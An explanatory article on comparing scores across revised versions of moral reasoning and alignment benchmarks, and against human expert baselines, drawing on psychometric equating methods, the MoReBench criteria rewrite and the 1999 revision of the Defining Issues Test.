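# Comparing scores across versions of moral reasoning and alignment benchmarks, and against human experts

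## Benchmark scores, versions and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Moral reasoning benchmarks consist of dilemmas, judgments on everyday conduct or questionnaires about values. Alignment benchmarks are broader and include tests of whether a system refuses harmful requests or treats groups of people fairly. Developers revise both kinds by dropping questions that have leaked into training data, rewording instructions and correcting the answer key. After each revision, the existing scores belong to an older version, and they may include the only human scores.

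In an invented example of this problem, the same group of people takes versions A and B of a moral reasoning benchmark. They average 70 on A, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 10, and 62 on B, with a standard deviation of 8. A panel of experts takes only version A, and an AI model takes only version B.

| Test-taker (all numbers invented) | Version A | Version B |
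|---|---|---|
| Group of people | 70 (SD 10) | 62 (SD 8) |
| Experts | 82 | no score |
| AI model | no score | 74 |

The model scored eight points below the experts, but the difference between versions could account for the whole gap, because the group of people also scored eight points lower on B than on A, though nothing about them had changed. The version could also account for more or less than the whole gap, because scores are closer together on B, so a point there may represent a larger difference between people than a point on A. To compare the model with the experts on one version, an analyst has to estimate either the model's score on A or the experts' score on B from the other scores. The analyst has to assume that A and B measure the same thing, and that changing the version would affect experts or a machine as it affected a group of ordinary people. Depending on the assumptions,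 an analyst could conclude from the same figures that the model is below the experts, level with them or above them.

### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a benchmark result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a procedure produce together on a certain date. With some subscripts left out, the formula is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

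where Y is the score, θ the model's ability at the time, b the benchmark, v its version, p the prompt or other procedure for putting the questions, r the computing resources the model may spend on its answers, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε the error. Costa does not fit this equation to data. It is a piece of bookkeeping, a list of what has to stay fixed before anyone may read a change in Y as a change in θ. For a human test-taker the list is much the same, with printed instructions in place of the prompt and a time limit in place of the computing budget.

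Definitions of a benchmark differ in how much of this list they include. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset and a scoring metric. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government-backed evaluation bodies, also requires evaluators to fix an evaluation protocol, which covers the choice of items (the individual questions), the prompt format, how the model is queried and how its outputs are scored. The network recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to vary if the aim is to find out the best a model can do.

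Here, a version means one fixed combination of items, instructions, scoring rule and exclusion rule (the rule for discarding unusable answers or careless test-takers). Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the publisher keeps the old name.

Changing the scoring criteria can change a benchmark's results considerably, as happened with *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark pairs moral dilemmas with criteria, written by professional philosophers, for what a good analysis should contain, and an AI judge decides whether a model's response meets each one. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar thought many of the criteria were too specific under the benchmark's own rules for writing them. They had AI models check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas, and rewrote 5,043. When the judge scored the same responses again, the mean score across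 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a version effect, the average difference between the same test-takers' scores on two versions. Here it is 18.4 points, even though the responses were identical. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Because the gains differed slightly, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and some models with very close scores changed rank. GPT-5.4 rose from ninth place to fifth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth. AI models did most of the rewriting of the criteria, which is a reason to doubt that the new criteria are better, but the size of the version effect doesn't depend on whether they are.

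It helps to separate ability, item difficulty and measurement error when interpreting such a shift. Ability is the test-taker's standing on the construct, which is the ability or disposition that a benchmark's makers want to measure. The term is standard, though slightly awkward for a moral disposition. Item difficulty is how hard a question is for a given population of test-takers. Measurement error is the part of a score that would change if the same test-taker sat an equivalent test again. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies IRT with language models as the test-takers. In the simplest IRT model, only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so an able test-taker on hard items can earn the same average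 as a weak one on easy items. The average alone does not distinguish these cases.

Equal average scores can also hide differences in consistency. In NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US standards agency, a set of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. In one, the models answered word problems about small tables of data, and in the other they marked arguments as valid or invalid. On the word problems, a model's repeated answers to the same question tended to be of similar quality, and most of the variation was between questions. Repeated answers to the same question varied more on the arguments task.

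NIST also separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider universe, because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions and another sample might have favored the other model. Comparisons between versions with different questions are also subject to this sampling error. Psychometricians, who specialize in psychological measurement, use the term reliability for the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers rather than measurement error.

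Some effects of question wording and layout on a score are systematic, so adding more questions does not average them out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats a yes/no moral verdict as a measurement and finds that the answer word, its printed position and its label all affect the verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which uses dilemmas about self-driving cars, very small changes to the option labels altered conclusions about what a model values. Wording and layout are therefore part of a benchmark's version, and changing either creates a new version.

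### Prediction, linking, equating and calibration

The statistical methods for this problem come from educational testing, where candidates sit different forms (editions) of one exam. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the standard example. Two students who took the test on different dates apply for the same scholarship, and one has a higher score. That student may know more, or may have had the easier form. Group averages have the same problem. If each year uses a different form and the mean on a 40-item test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, the candidates may have improved, the test may have become easier, or both.

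Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the need to compare scores across test versions to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers produced several forms to prevent cheating and distributed the items among them at random so that the forms would be about equally hard. The SAT, the American college admissions test, had two editions in 1938 and by 1941 was using an anchor to connect them. An anchor is a set of items, people or AI systems common to two versions, which lets an analyst separate a version's difficulty from the ability of those who took it.

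Prediction is one of several operations with similar names. It estimates what a test-taker would score on another version, with as little error as possible. It works in only one direction. Someone with an exceptional score on version A probably had some luck, so the best guess for their score on version B is closer to the average. Using that guess to predict their score on A moves it toward the average again, so it does not return the original score.

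Linking is any statistical method that relates scores on one test or version to scores on another. It produces a conversion, which is a function or table that turns one score into the other.

Equating is the strictest form of linking. After two versions of a test are successfully equated, their scores can be used interchangeably for any purpose, and it should not matter to test-takers which version they take. Moses lists six requirements for equating, the first of which is that both versions measure the same construct. A looser link can still make two scales comparable, but the result then depends on the group of people who supplied the data. Kolen notes that equating can adjust for differences in difficulty but not for differences in content.

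Two benchmark revisions in Costa's audit illustrate the distinction between linking and equating. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has different items, different answer options and heavier demands on reasoning. An analyst can link the two tests, but the result is not an equating, because MMLU-Pro is not another form of MMLU. The second revision is to METR's Time Horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete half the time. The benchmark kept its purpose between versions 1.0 and 1.1, but across the seven systems with scores on both, the relation on a logarithmic scale had a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the revision changed every system's score by the same factor. The sample is small and the lower end of the interval is close to 1, but the result is evidence against converting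 scores by adding a constant on the logarithmic scale.

Item calibration estimates the difficulty and other properties of individual questions, rather than total scores, on a common scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does this for large AI benchmarks by splitting the items into subsets and calibrating each separately. Every model has answered every item, which is rare in human testing, so the models can serve as the anchor that puts the subsets on the same scale.

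Baseline calibration instead expresses a model's score relative to human scores, such as the averages for lay people and experts. An expert baseline is the score of a defined group of human experts on a stated version under stated conditions. NAAIMES recommends human baselines because, without them, a score of 10% could be strong or poor. Zhu and Lazar make the same complaint about MoReBench. Philosophers wrote its criteria, but no group of people wrote analyses for the judge to score, so a model that satisfies 60% of the criteria might be below, at or above human level. The invented case needs both linking and baseline calibration, because the experts scored 82 on a version that the model never took.

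### What a higher moral score can mean

The answer key to a moral benchmark depends on the source its developers choose, whereas 7 × 8 is 56 in every version of an arithmetic test. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by origin. Some use scenarios written to fit moral theories such as utilitarianism, while others use judgments collected from surveys, crowdworkers or an internet forum where users judge each other's conduct. Two versions whose keys come from different sources may measure different constructs, even if they share a name and most of their questions.

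Some benchmarks score models by how closely they agree with the public. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) correlates models' moral ratings with answers to the World Values Survey (1,045 country-topic pairs) and to Pew Research Center polls (312 pairs). A model that reproduced public opinion exactly, including any opinions that most ethicists think mistaken, would get the top score.

Another possible meaning is agreement with experts, which depends on the task. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the criteria for a good analysis, as philosophers had done for MoReBench. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, but the same models' free-form analyses scored only 68.2 to 71.9 against the same lists. The gap was wider for four much smaller models, at 81.2% to 86.2% for criteria and 53.5 to 58.4 for analyses. The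 small models therefore nearly matched the leading ones at writing criteria but scored far lower on free-form analyses. Listing considerations on request shows that a model can produce them. A free-form analysis is harder in one respect, because the model has to choose what to include, but an omission may reflect style more than ignorance.

Other instruments give higher scores for preferring a certain kind of argument. The Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire for people, is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to abstract principle. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, cites a finding that GPT-4 scores about as high on the test as graduate students do. That result is hard to interpret, because a language model may simply have picked up the vocabulary of the higher stages. In *Reasoning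 or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models overwhelmingly produced language of the two highest stages, regardless of their size or how they were prompted, and some models' stated justifications didn't match the actions they chose. In people, high-stage arguments are less common and come late in development.

Most readers of these comparisons probably have quality of reasoning in mind. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests mostly check whether a model predicts the right verdict, in scenarios that already highlight the morally important features. They instead score five abilities, among them picking out the relevant features, weighing them, and noticing when information is missing. MINT Lab reports that models generally beat non-expert people when the scenarios came from published datasets. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried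 the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Both experiments covered the same five abilities, but the ranking of humans and models changed with the scenarios.

In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) formally explain why a model's agreement with a population can differ from the quality of its moral reasoning. Matching a population's values means predicting P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments *j* that a population *π* gives on a question *q*. Applying moral norms means producing a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from the principles of some theory *T*. A model can match a population's values without a valid argument. It can also argue validly from a theory whose conclusions the public rejects, in which case reasoning well lowers its agreement score. Their example is concern about harm, which several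 questionnaires measure. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total harm. Both would score high on concern about harm but disagree about what to do.

Many benchmarks combine these meanings in one number. On MoReBench, the final answers of reasoning models met 85.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes and 64.9% of those about a logical process. A revision that added criteria on harm and cut some on logic would raise the average of every model with this profile. The new version would look easier, but it would measure something somewhat different, so no conversion could make the two totals comparable.

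A benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Model rankings often correlated only weakly between safety benchmarks in the same group. Rankings on the accuracy version of one well-known social bias test were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

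## Why the same people score differently on two versions

A simple statistical model splits each score into parts, only some of which a conversion can adjust. For person *p* taking version *v*,

$$X_{pv} = \mu + \theta_p + \beta_v + \gamma_{pv} + \varepsilon_{pv}$$

Here X is the score and μ is the mean over all people and both versions. θ is the person's ability, measured as a distance above or below μ. β is how much a version raises or lowers everyone's score, so the version effect is the difference between the two versions' values of β. γ is the person-by-version interaction, which is how much better or worse the person does on this version than you would expect from their ability and the version's overall difficulty. ε is measurement error.

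In the invented example from the previous section, a group averaged 70 on version A and 62 on version B, so μ is 66 and β is +4 for A and −4 for B. Suppose two members of the group, one of them a nurse, both have an ability five points above the mean. Leaving measurement error aside, both score 75 on A. Ability and difficulty alone would give both of them 67 on B, but several dilemmas on B take place in hospitals, and the nurse gets 70 while the other person gets 64. An analyst who adds eight points to correct for the harder version gets 78 and 72. These average 75, as they should, but the nurse's score is three points too high and the other person's is three points too low.

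A more complicated formula would not solve this, because any conversion gives everyone who scored 64 on B the same converted score, whatever the reason for their 64. Equating can therefore remove the version effect but not the interaction, except for the part that comes from a difference in spread. If scores are more spread out on one version, this model counts the difference in spread as interaction, because that version raises high scores and lowers low ones. This part depends on the score, so a linear conversion can remove it by stretching the scale as well as shifting it.

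If each person takes each version only once, researchers cannot separate γ from ε. If someone does unexpectedly badly on B, the hospital dilemmas may not have suited them (γ), or they may have slept badly (ε). To tell these apart, researchers need repeated sittings or an estimate of each version's reliability.

### The Defining Issues Test

The psychologist James Rest and his colleagues published the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 1974 as a quicker alternative to Lawrence Kohlberg's interviews about moral dilemmas. The original version, DIT1, has six dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. In another, someone recognizes a neighbor as an escaped prisoner who has lived an exemplary life since his escape. Each dilemma has 12 short items, mostly questions a person might consider when deciding. Test-takers rate the importance of each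 item on a five-point scale and then rank the four most important. They also say what the character should do, but the main scores depend only on the ratings and rankings.

Most of the items represent one of three schemas. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes schemas as general knowledge structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations. People using the personal interest schema (corresponding to Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3) justify a decision by what the people involved, and those close to them, stand to gain or lose. People using the maintaining norms schema (stage 4) appeal to law, duty and the established order. In the postconventional schema (stages 5 and 6), moral obligations rest on shared ideals that are open to scrutiny.

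In one dilemma from the newer version, DIT2, a father in northern India thinks about stealing food during a famine from a rich man who is hoarding it. The items to rank include whether it is only natural for a loving father to steal (personal interest schema), whether the community's laws should be upheld (maintaining norms), and which values will be the basis for social cooperation (postconventional). The test also includes a few items that sound impressive but mean nothing, such as whether "the epitome of eating" is reconcilable with "the culpability of stealing". Anyone who ranks several of these highly is probably choosing items by how they sound.

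The test stayed the same for about 25 years. Then, in *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) changed three things at once: the dilemmas and items, the scoring formula, and the rules for discarding careless respondents. They gave both versions to the same 200 people: 47 ninth graders, 35 new college freshmen, 65 college seniors, and 53 students in graduate or professional school.

### Two scores from the same answers

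The older formula, the P index, uses only the rankings. A postconventional item earns four points if the test-taker ranks it first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. The scorer adds the points over the six dilemmas and expresses the total as a percentage of 60. Someone who ranks postconventional items only first and third in every dilemma earns 36 points and a P score of 60. The maximum score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. If a test-taker leaves a rank blank, the scorer recalculates the percentage without the points for that rank.

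P ignores the ratings, and it ignores how people treat the less advanced items. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, proposed the N2 index to make use of both. The idea came partly from an ethics program for dentistry students, who gave postconventional items more priority after the program and also became readier to reject simplistic ones. Before a final rescaling, the formula is

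$$N2 = P + 3 \times \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{post}} - \bar{r}_{\text{personal}}}{s}$$

The two averages are the person's mean ratings of the postconventional and personal interest items, where higher numbers mean greater importance, and *s* is the standard deviation of that person's ratings of all those items. The weight of three is there to give the two parts about the same spread. The P in this formula differs slightly from the ordinary P score because a blank rank counts as a failure to choose a postconventional item. The last step rescales N2 to have the same mean and standard deviation as P in a sample of 1,115 people.

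Changing the index can produce an interaction even if nobody's answers change. Two people who rank the same items in the same order get the same P score. If one of them rates the personal interest items almost as highly as the postconventional ones, that person gets a lower N2 score. The effect is limited in practice, since P and N2 correlated at .95 and .94 in two samples of more than 900 people.

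The choice of index can also change the average score. *Alchemy and Beyond* includes a study of 263 students who were tested as freshmen and again as seniors, with the same answers scored on both indexes.

| | P index | N2 index |
|---|---|---|
| Freshmen | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| Seniors | 45.8 | 49.2 |

The average gain over college was about 10 points on either index, but N2 scores averaged about 3.4 points higher than P scores at both times. The rescaling had made the two averages equal in another sample, but not in this one. A researcher who compared the freshmen's P scores with the seniors' N2 scores would therefore report a gain of about 13.4 points, while comparing the freshmen's N2 scores with the seniors' P scores would give about 6.6.

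This kind of version effect is the easiest to remove, as long as someone has kept the original answers. Researchers can rescore the old answers with the new formula, as Zhu and Lazar did with stored responses to MoReBench, so no conversion is needed. Rest and colleagues offered free rescoring to researchers with old DIT1 data.

### Items, wording and response format

New items are harder to deal with, because nobody knows how earlier test-takers would have answered them. On a test without right answers, an item's difficulty means how readily people give weight to it. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports the average rating that 44,742 American undergraduates gave each DIT2 item, from 1 (no importance) to 5 (great importance). In the famine dilemma, the average postconventional item scored 0.10 points above the average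 personal interest item. In a dilemma about whether a school board should hold a contentious public meeting, the difference was 0.86. Replacing the school board dilemma with another like the famine dilemma would therefore lower the rating part of most people's N2 scores, even though their moral judgment would be the same.

Single items vary even more. One personal interest item in a dilemma about a newspaper reporter averaged 4.36, higher than any postconventional item on the test. The schemas can still be in the right order overall. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an item response analysis of 55,319 completed DITs, found that the order of the stages in the data fitted the theory well. But that order doesn't determine how hard a particular set of five or six dilemmas will be.

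Wording can also become outdated. DIT1 refers to the Vietnam War as a current event and calls Asian Americans "Orientals". By the 1990s, such details could have distracted or annoyed students, or left them unsure what an item meant. If these details affected everyone equally, they would contribute only to the version effect. They more likely affected some people more than others, such as those too young to remember the war, and if so, they would also contribute to the interaction.

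Response format can change a result even when the dilemma and the scoring theory are the same. Kohlberg's interviews required people to produce an argument and defend it, whereas the DIT requires them only to recognize one. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* compares this to an old telephone number, which is easier to pick from a list of five than to recall. Interviewers rarely found postconventional reasoning in any country, but it is much more common on the DIT. People may understand an argument they could not have put into words. They may also pick one only because it sounds right, which is one reason the DIT includes meaningless items.

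### Order and fatigue

The six-dilemma DIT takes about 45 to 55 minutes, so anyone who takes two versions is likely to be tired by the end. They may also have learned from the first version what kind of item to look for, or try to answer consistently. In the 1999 study, half the participants took DIT1 first and half took DIT2 first (counterbalancing), so these effects should roughly cancel out in the overall averages. They don't cancel out in an individual's scores, because each person took the tests in only one order. Rest and colleagues found no significant effect of order on any of their main measures.

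Participants took the two versions in random order, except for 37 dentistry students who had already taken DIT1 as a course requirement and then volunteered for DIT2 and the other questionnaires. These students made up 70% of the graduate and professional group, the highest-scoring of the four groups. That group's average was almost the same on both versions. The versions may be equally hard at that level, or a difference in difficulty may have offset a difference in motivation between the required test and the voluntary one.

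### Discarding careless respondents

A rule for discarding respondents doesn't change the remaining people's scores, but it can change the group's average, spread and correlations. Both sets of DIT checks cover the same four problems but use different thresholds.

| Problem | Old checks discard a person for | New checks discard a person for |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | more than 8 contradictions between ratings and top two rankings on one dilemma, or contradictions on more than two dilemmas | a weighted total of contradictions above 200, on a scale from 0 to 600 |
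| Missing answers | leaving out two whole dilemmas | more than 3 missing ratings on two dilemmas, or more than 6 missing ranks |
| Choosing meaningless items | 8 or more points for ranking them highly | more than 10 points |
| Rating everything the same | more than 8 identical ratings on more than one dilemma | 11 identical ratings on two or more dilemmas |

A contradiction occurs when, for example, someone ranks one item first but rates another as more important. Rest and colleagues set the new thresholds by trial and error. They filled in fake questionnaires that ought to fail, some with answers from a table of random numbers and others with bubbles marked in the shape of a Christmas tree, and looked for thresholds that caught all of them. They also wanted to avoid weakening the expected correlations, such as the one between DIT scores and education. If they tuned the thresholds on these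 200 people, the stronger correlations they report afterwards are partly a result of the tuning. They acknowledge that other samples might need different thresholds.

The old checks kept 154 of the 200 participants (77%), and the new checks on DIT2 kept 192 (96%). The difference was largest among the youngest. The old checks discarded 58% of the ninth graders, and the new checks discarded 11%. Among graduate and professional students, the old checks discarded 8% and the new checks discarded one student. Some of the discarded ninth graders were probably not careless. A 14-year-old who takes the test seriously but only half understands the items could easily rank one first and then rate another higher. A strict check would remove that student for the immaturity in moral thinking that the test is meant to measure.

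Researchers do not always use the same thresholds under the same test name. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* used DIT2 but gives a score above 8 on the meaningless items as possible grounds for exclusion, while the 1999 threshold is above 10. *The influence of moral reasoning on adolescent decision-making and stress responses* reports N2 scores from a Chinese DIT2 but describes six dilemmas with six justifications each, whereas the 1999 test has five dilemmas with 12 items each. The description may be a mistake, but if it is accurate, the scores come from a different version.

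### What the 1999 study shows about level

These are the average scores by education level, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Education level | DIT1 with P index and old checks (154 people) | DIT2 with N2 index and new checks (192 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 (10.0) | 20.5 (9.7) |
| College freshmen | 28.7 (11.5) | 30.6 (14.4) |
| College seniors | 33.7 (14.1) | 40.4 (13.6) |
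| Graduate or professional school | 53.9 (13.1) | 53.3 (11.5) |

The table cannot show whether the versions are about equally hard, because Rest and colleagues rescaled the N2 scores to the mean (37.85) and standard deviation (17.19) of the P scores, which removes any overall difference in level. If DIT2 had been 15 points harder for everyone, the published means would be the same. The note under the table says that the adjustment applies to "DIT1-N2", but this must be a slip for DIT2-N2, as the table has no DIT1-N2 column. Notes to two other tables in the paper contain the same slip.

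Differences between education levels remain after the rescaling. College seniors averaged 6.7 points more on DIT2, while ninth graders averaged 2.5 points less. The two columns do not contain exactly the same people, so this apparent interaction may not mean that the new version favors seniors in particular. Based on the published percentages, about 20 ninth graders remained in the DIT1 column and about 42 in the DIT2 column. Both columns average about 37.8 overall. Because the DIT2 column has twice as many ninth graders, the lowest-scoring group, raising its average to match raised every score in it. With the same mix of education levels as the DIT1 column, its average would be about 40.

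The different mix could therefore explain roughly two of the seniors' 6.7 points. The rest may be a real interaction, or the old checks may have excluded seniors who would have scored well. Separate averages for the seniors who passed both sets of checks would be the natural way to find out, but the paper doesn't include them.

### Which of the three changes mattered

Rest and colleagues judged the versions mainly by validity, meaning whether scores relate to other things as the theory predicts. Their criteria included correlations with education level and with support for civil liberties, measured by a 40-item questionnaire about human rights. Critics had argued that the DIT really measures liberal politics, so the researchers also calculated the civil liberties correlation with political conservatism and religious fundamentalism held constant. They then scored each set of dilemmas both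 the old way and the new way.

| Dilemmas and items | Index and checks | People | Education | Human rights | Human rights, with politics and religion held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 154 | .62 | .48 | .40 |
| New | Old | 154 | .62 | .55 | .42 |
| Old | New | 183 | .68 | .54 | .52 |
| New | New | 192 | .69 | .50 | .51 |

The new dilemmas alone left the correlation with education at .62, while the new index and checks alone raised it to .68. The last column shows a similar pattern, with gains of .02 from the new dilemmas and .12 from the new index and checks. The authors had expected the modern wording to help and were surprised that it made so little difference. The simple correlation with human rights attitudes fits the pattern less neatly, since on the new dilemmas it fell from .55 to .50 under the new index and checks.

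The gain in the correlation with education is also less certain than it appears in the paper. Rest and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 6.72 for the difference between .62 and .69, which would be very strong evidence. Williams's test, a standard method for comparing two correlations that share a variable, gives only about 1.6 when applied to the published correlations, assuming both come from the same 154 people. That is below the usual threshold for significance.

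The index and the checks also changed together in this table. Rest and colleagues tried the remaining combinations, such as the old index with the new checks, and found mostly intermediate results. The new checks strengthened the correlations even though they were more lenient. Their explanation is that the old checks removed so many low-scoring ninth graders that the remaining people were more alike, and correlations tend to be weaker in a narrower range of people. If that is right, part of the improvement comes from a change in the sample rather than from better measurement of any individual.

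*Alchemy and Beyond* gives better evidence about the effect of the index alone, because it always compares P and N2 in the same people. In two samples of about 1,000, N2 separated four education levels more clearly than P, with *F* statistics of 293 against 249 in one sample and 294 against 203 in the other. But N2 was no better at predicting moral comprehension or prosocial behavior, and P was slightly better at predicting civil libertarian attitudes.

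### High correlations and interchangeable scores

DIT1 scores on the P index correlated at .71 with DIT2 scores on the N2 index. When both versions used N2 and the new checks, the correlation was .79, among 178 people. Measurement error lowers a correlation like this, since two imperfect tests would disagree somewhat even if they measured exactly the same thing. Psychologists correct for unreliability by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

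$$r^{*}_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

The study estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the separate dilemmas put people in a similar order. Alpha was .76 for DIT1 with P and .81 for DIT2 with N2. Correcting the correlation of .71 for unreliability gives .71/√(.76 × .81), or about .90. Rest and colleagues give a range of .95 to .99, depending on the sample and the index, and conclude that the two versions correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow.

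Their range fits the comparison that used N2 on both versions. The 1997 paper gives reliabilities of .80 and .83 for N2 on the original dilemmas. With a correlation of .79 and a DIT2 reliability of .81, the corrected correlations are .98 and .96. For the comparison between P and N2, the corrected correlation would reach .95 only if the reliability of DIT2 were about .74. That is possible, because the .81 comes from the larger sample with more ninth graders, and a more varied sample tends to raise reliability. The .90 is therefore probably somewhat too low, but the case for near-perfect agreement is still stronger when both versions use the same index than when the old test as a whole is compared with the new one.

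Another result supports the view that the old and new dilemmas measure much the same thing. When Rest and colleagues pooled all 11 dilemmas, alpha rose to .90. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with test length, gives the same .90 when a five-dilemma test with an alpha of .81 is lengthened to 11 similar dilemmas. The greater length is therefore enough to explain the rise, though Rest and colleagues speculate that each version covers somewhat different subdomains of morality.

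Even so, a DIT1 score isn't interchangeable with a DIT2 score, because a correlation describes only whether people keep their relative positions. If every DIT2 score went up by 20 points, the correlation would stay at .79, but anyone who compared a new score with an old one would be off by 20 points. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help, because it estimates how closely error-free scores would correlate, and the scores people actually receive contain error.

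A person's two scores can differ a lot even when the versions' averages are equal. If both versions have a standard deviation of 17.19 and correlate at .71, the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If those differences are normally distributed, about 44% of people would get scores more than 10 points apart. Given the published reliabilities, measurement error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. The interaction would account for the rest of the variance, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. With N2 on both versions and a reliability of .80 for DIT1, the same calculation leaves only about 3 points for the interaction. These figures are rough because the reliabilities and correlations come from overlapping but different samples, but they suggest that changing the index and checks affected individual scores more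 than changing the dilemmas did.

The correlation between versions also depends on how varied the participants are. The 200 participants ranged from ninth graders to graduate students, and two tests that both separate children from adults will correlate fairly well for that reason alone. With education level held constant, the correlation between DIT1 and DIT2 fell to .62. Comparisons among ethicists, or between a high-scoring group and its own experts, cover a narrow range of people, so rankings from the two versions will match less closely.

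### Other versions of the test

A later study, *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas* by Choi, Han and colleagues, compared versions with different response formats. In the behavioral DIT, a three-dilemma test derived from DIT1, people choose one of several options instead of rating and ranking 12 items. The 353 college students in the study took both this test and the three-dilemma short form of DIT1. Their scores on the two correlated at .71, or .87 after correction for unreliability. Because these students, with an average age of 18.6, were a much narrower group than the 1999 sample, the matching uncorrected correlation does not show that the two pairs of versions agree equally well. The behavioral DIT took 6.5 minutes on average, compared with at least 20 minutes for DIT1 in earlier research. Online participants took the tests in random order, but the 108 who came to the laboratory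 always took the behavioral version first.

The short form of DIT1, which has half the dilemmas, gives less reliable scores than the full form. *Alchemy and Beyond* calculated both sets of scores from the same answers, so only the number of dilemmas differed. In the larger of its two reliability samples, the reliability of P fell from .76 to .63 and that of N2 from .80 to .70. The short form was also less sensitive to change. Across four studies of ethics teaching with 502 students in total, the *t* statistic for the gain in N2 fell from 13.9 to 10.4. A shorter version gives each person a less precise score even if it is no easier or harder, and converting the scores cannot restore the lost precision.

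One would most expect an interaction in versions written for particular professions, as with the nurse in the invented example. The Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument follows the design of DIT2 but uses dilemmas from engineering projects. In *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024) gave the engineering test to 425 first-year students and DIT2 to 440 others. Each student took only one test, to avoid survey fatigue. One of the three universities used only the engineering test and another used only DIT2, so a difference between the two sets of scores could come from the tests, the students or the universities.

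Cimino and colleagues also cite earlier research in which older and more experienced engineering students tended to score higher on the engineering test than on DIT2. The usual explanation is that these students recognize when an engineering problem calls for a principled answer. If so, a score conversion between the two tests that fits experienced students would be inaccurate for beginners.

Evidence of this kind is scarce for moral tests in general. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of tests that involve life-and-death decisions and found that researchers had seldom checked how the tests relate to one another.

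## Collecting data that separate a version's difficulty from its takers' ability

When one group takes version A of a benchmark and a different group takes version B, the two averages alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the versions and how much from the groups. The data must connect the versions through, for example, people who took both, randomly assigned groups, or a set of questions that everyone answered.

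Moses describes the designs that testing programs use to collect such data. These are the four main ones.

| Design | Who takes what | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | Everyone takes A, then B | Taking A doesn't affect scores on B | Fatigue or practice looks like a difference in difficulty |
| Counterbalanced | Half take A first, half take B first | Going second has the same effect on both versions | One version is better practice for the other than the reverse |
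| Randomly equivalent groups | Chance decides who takes A and who takes B | The groups are large enough to be alike | Small groups differ by luck |
| Different groups with an anchor | One group takes A, another takes B, and both answer the anchor items | The anchor relates to each version in the same way in both groups | Leaked or altered anchor items make one group look more able than it is |

### The same people take both versions

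In a single-group design, the average difference between people's two scores is the version effect, provided that taking the first test doesn't change how they do on the second. Long tests often do change it. If everyone takes A before B, fatigue lowers everyone's second score by three points, and B is eight points harder than A, then B will look eleven points harder.

Counterbalancing solves this problem by having half the sample take each version first. Each version then loses three points in half the sample, so both averages fall by 1.5 and the difference is eight again. Researchers can also measure the order effect by comparing people who took a version first with people who took it second. The 1999 study of the Defining Issues Test largely used counterbalancing.

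Counterbalancing does not work if the two orders have different effects. For example, version A might contain a worked example of how to weigh competing duties, which would help people on B, but not the reverse. Analysts can then discard the affected data, for instance by keeping only the first test each person took, which leaves a comparison between two random groups.

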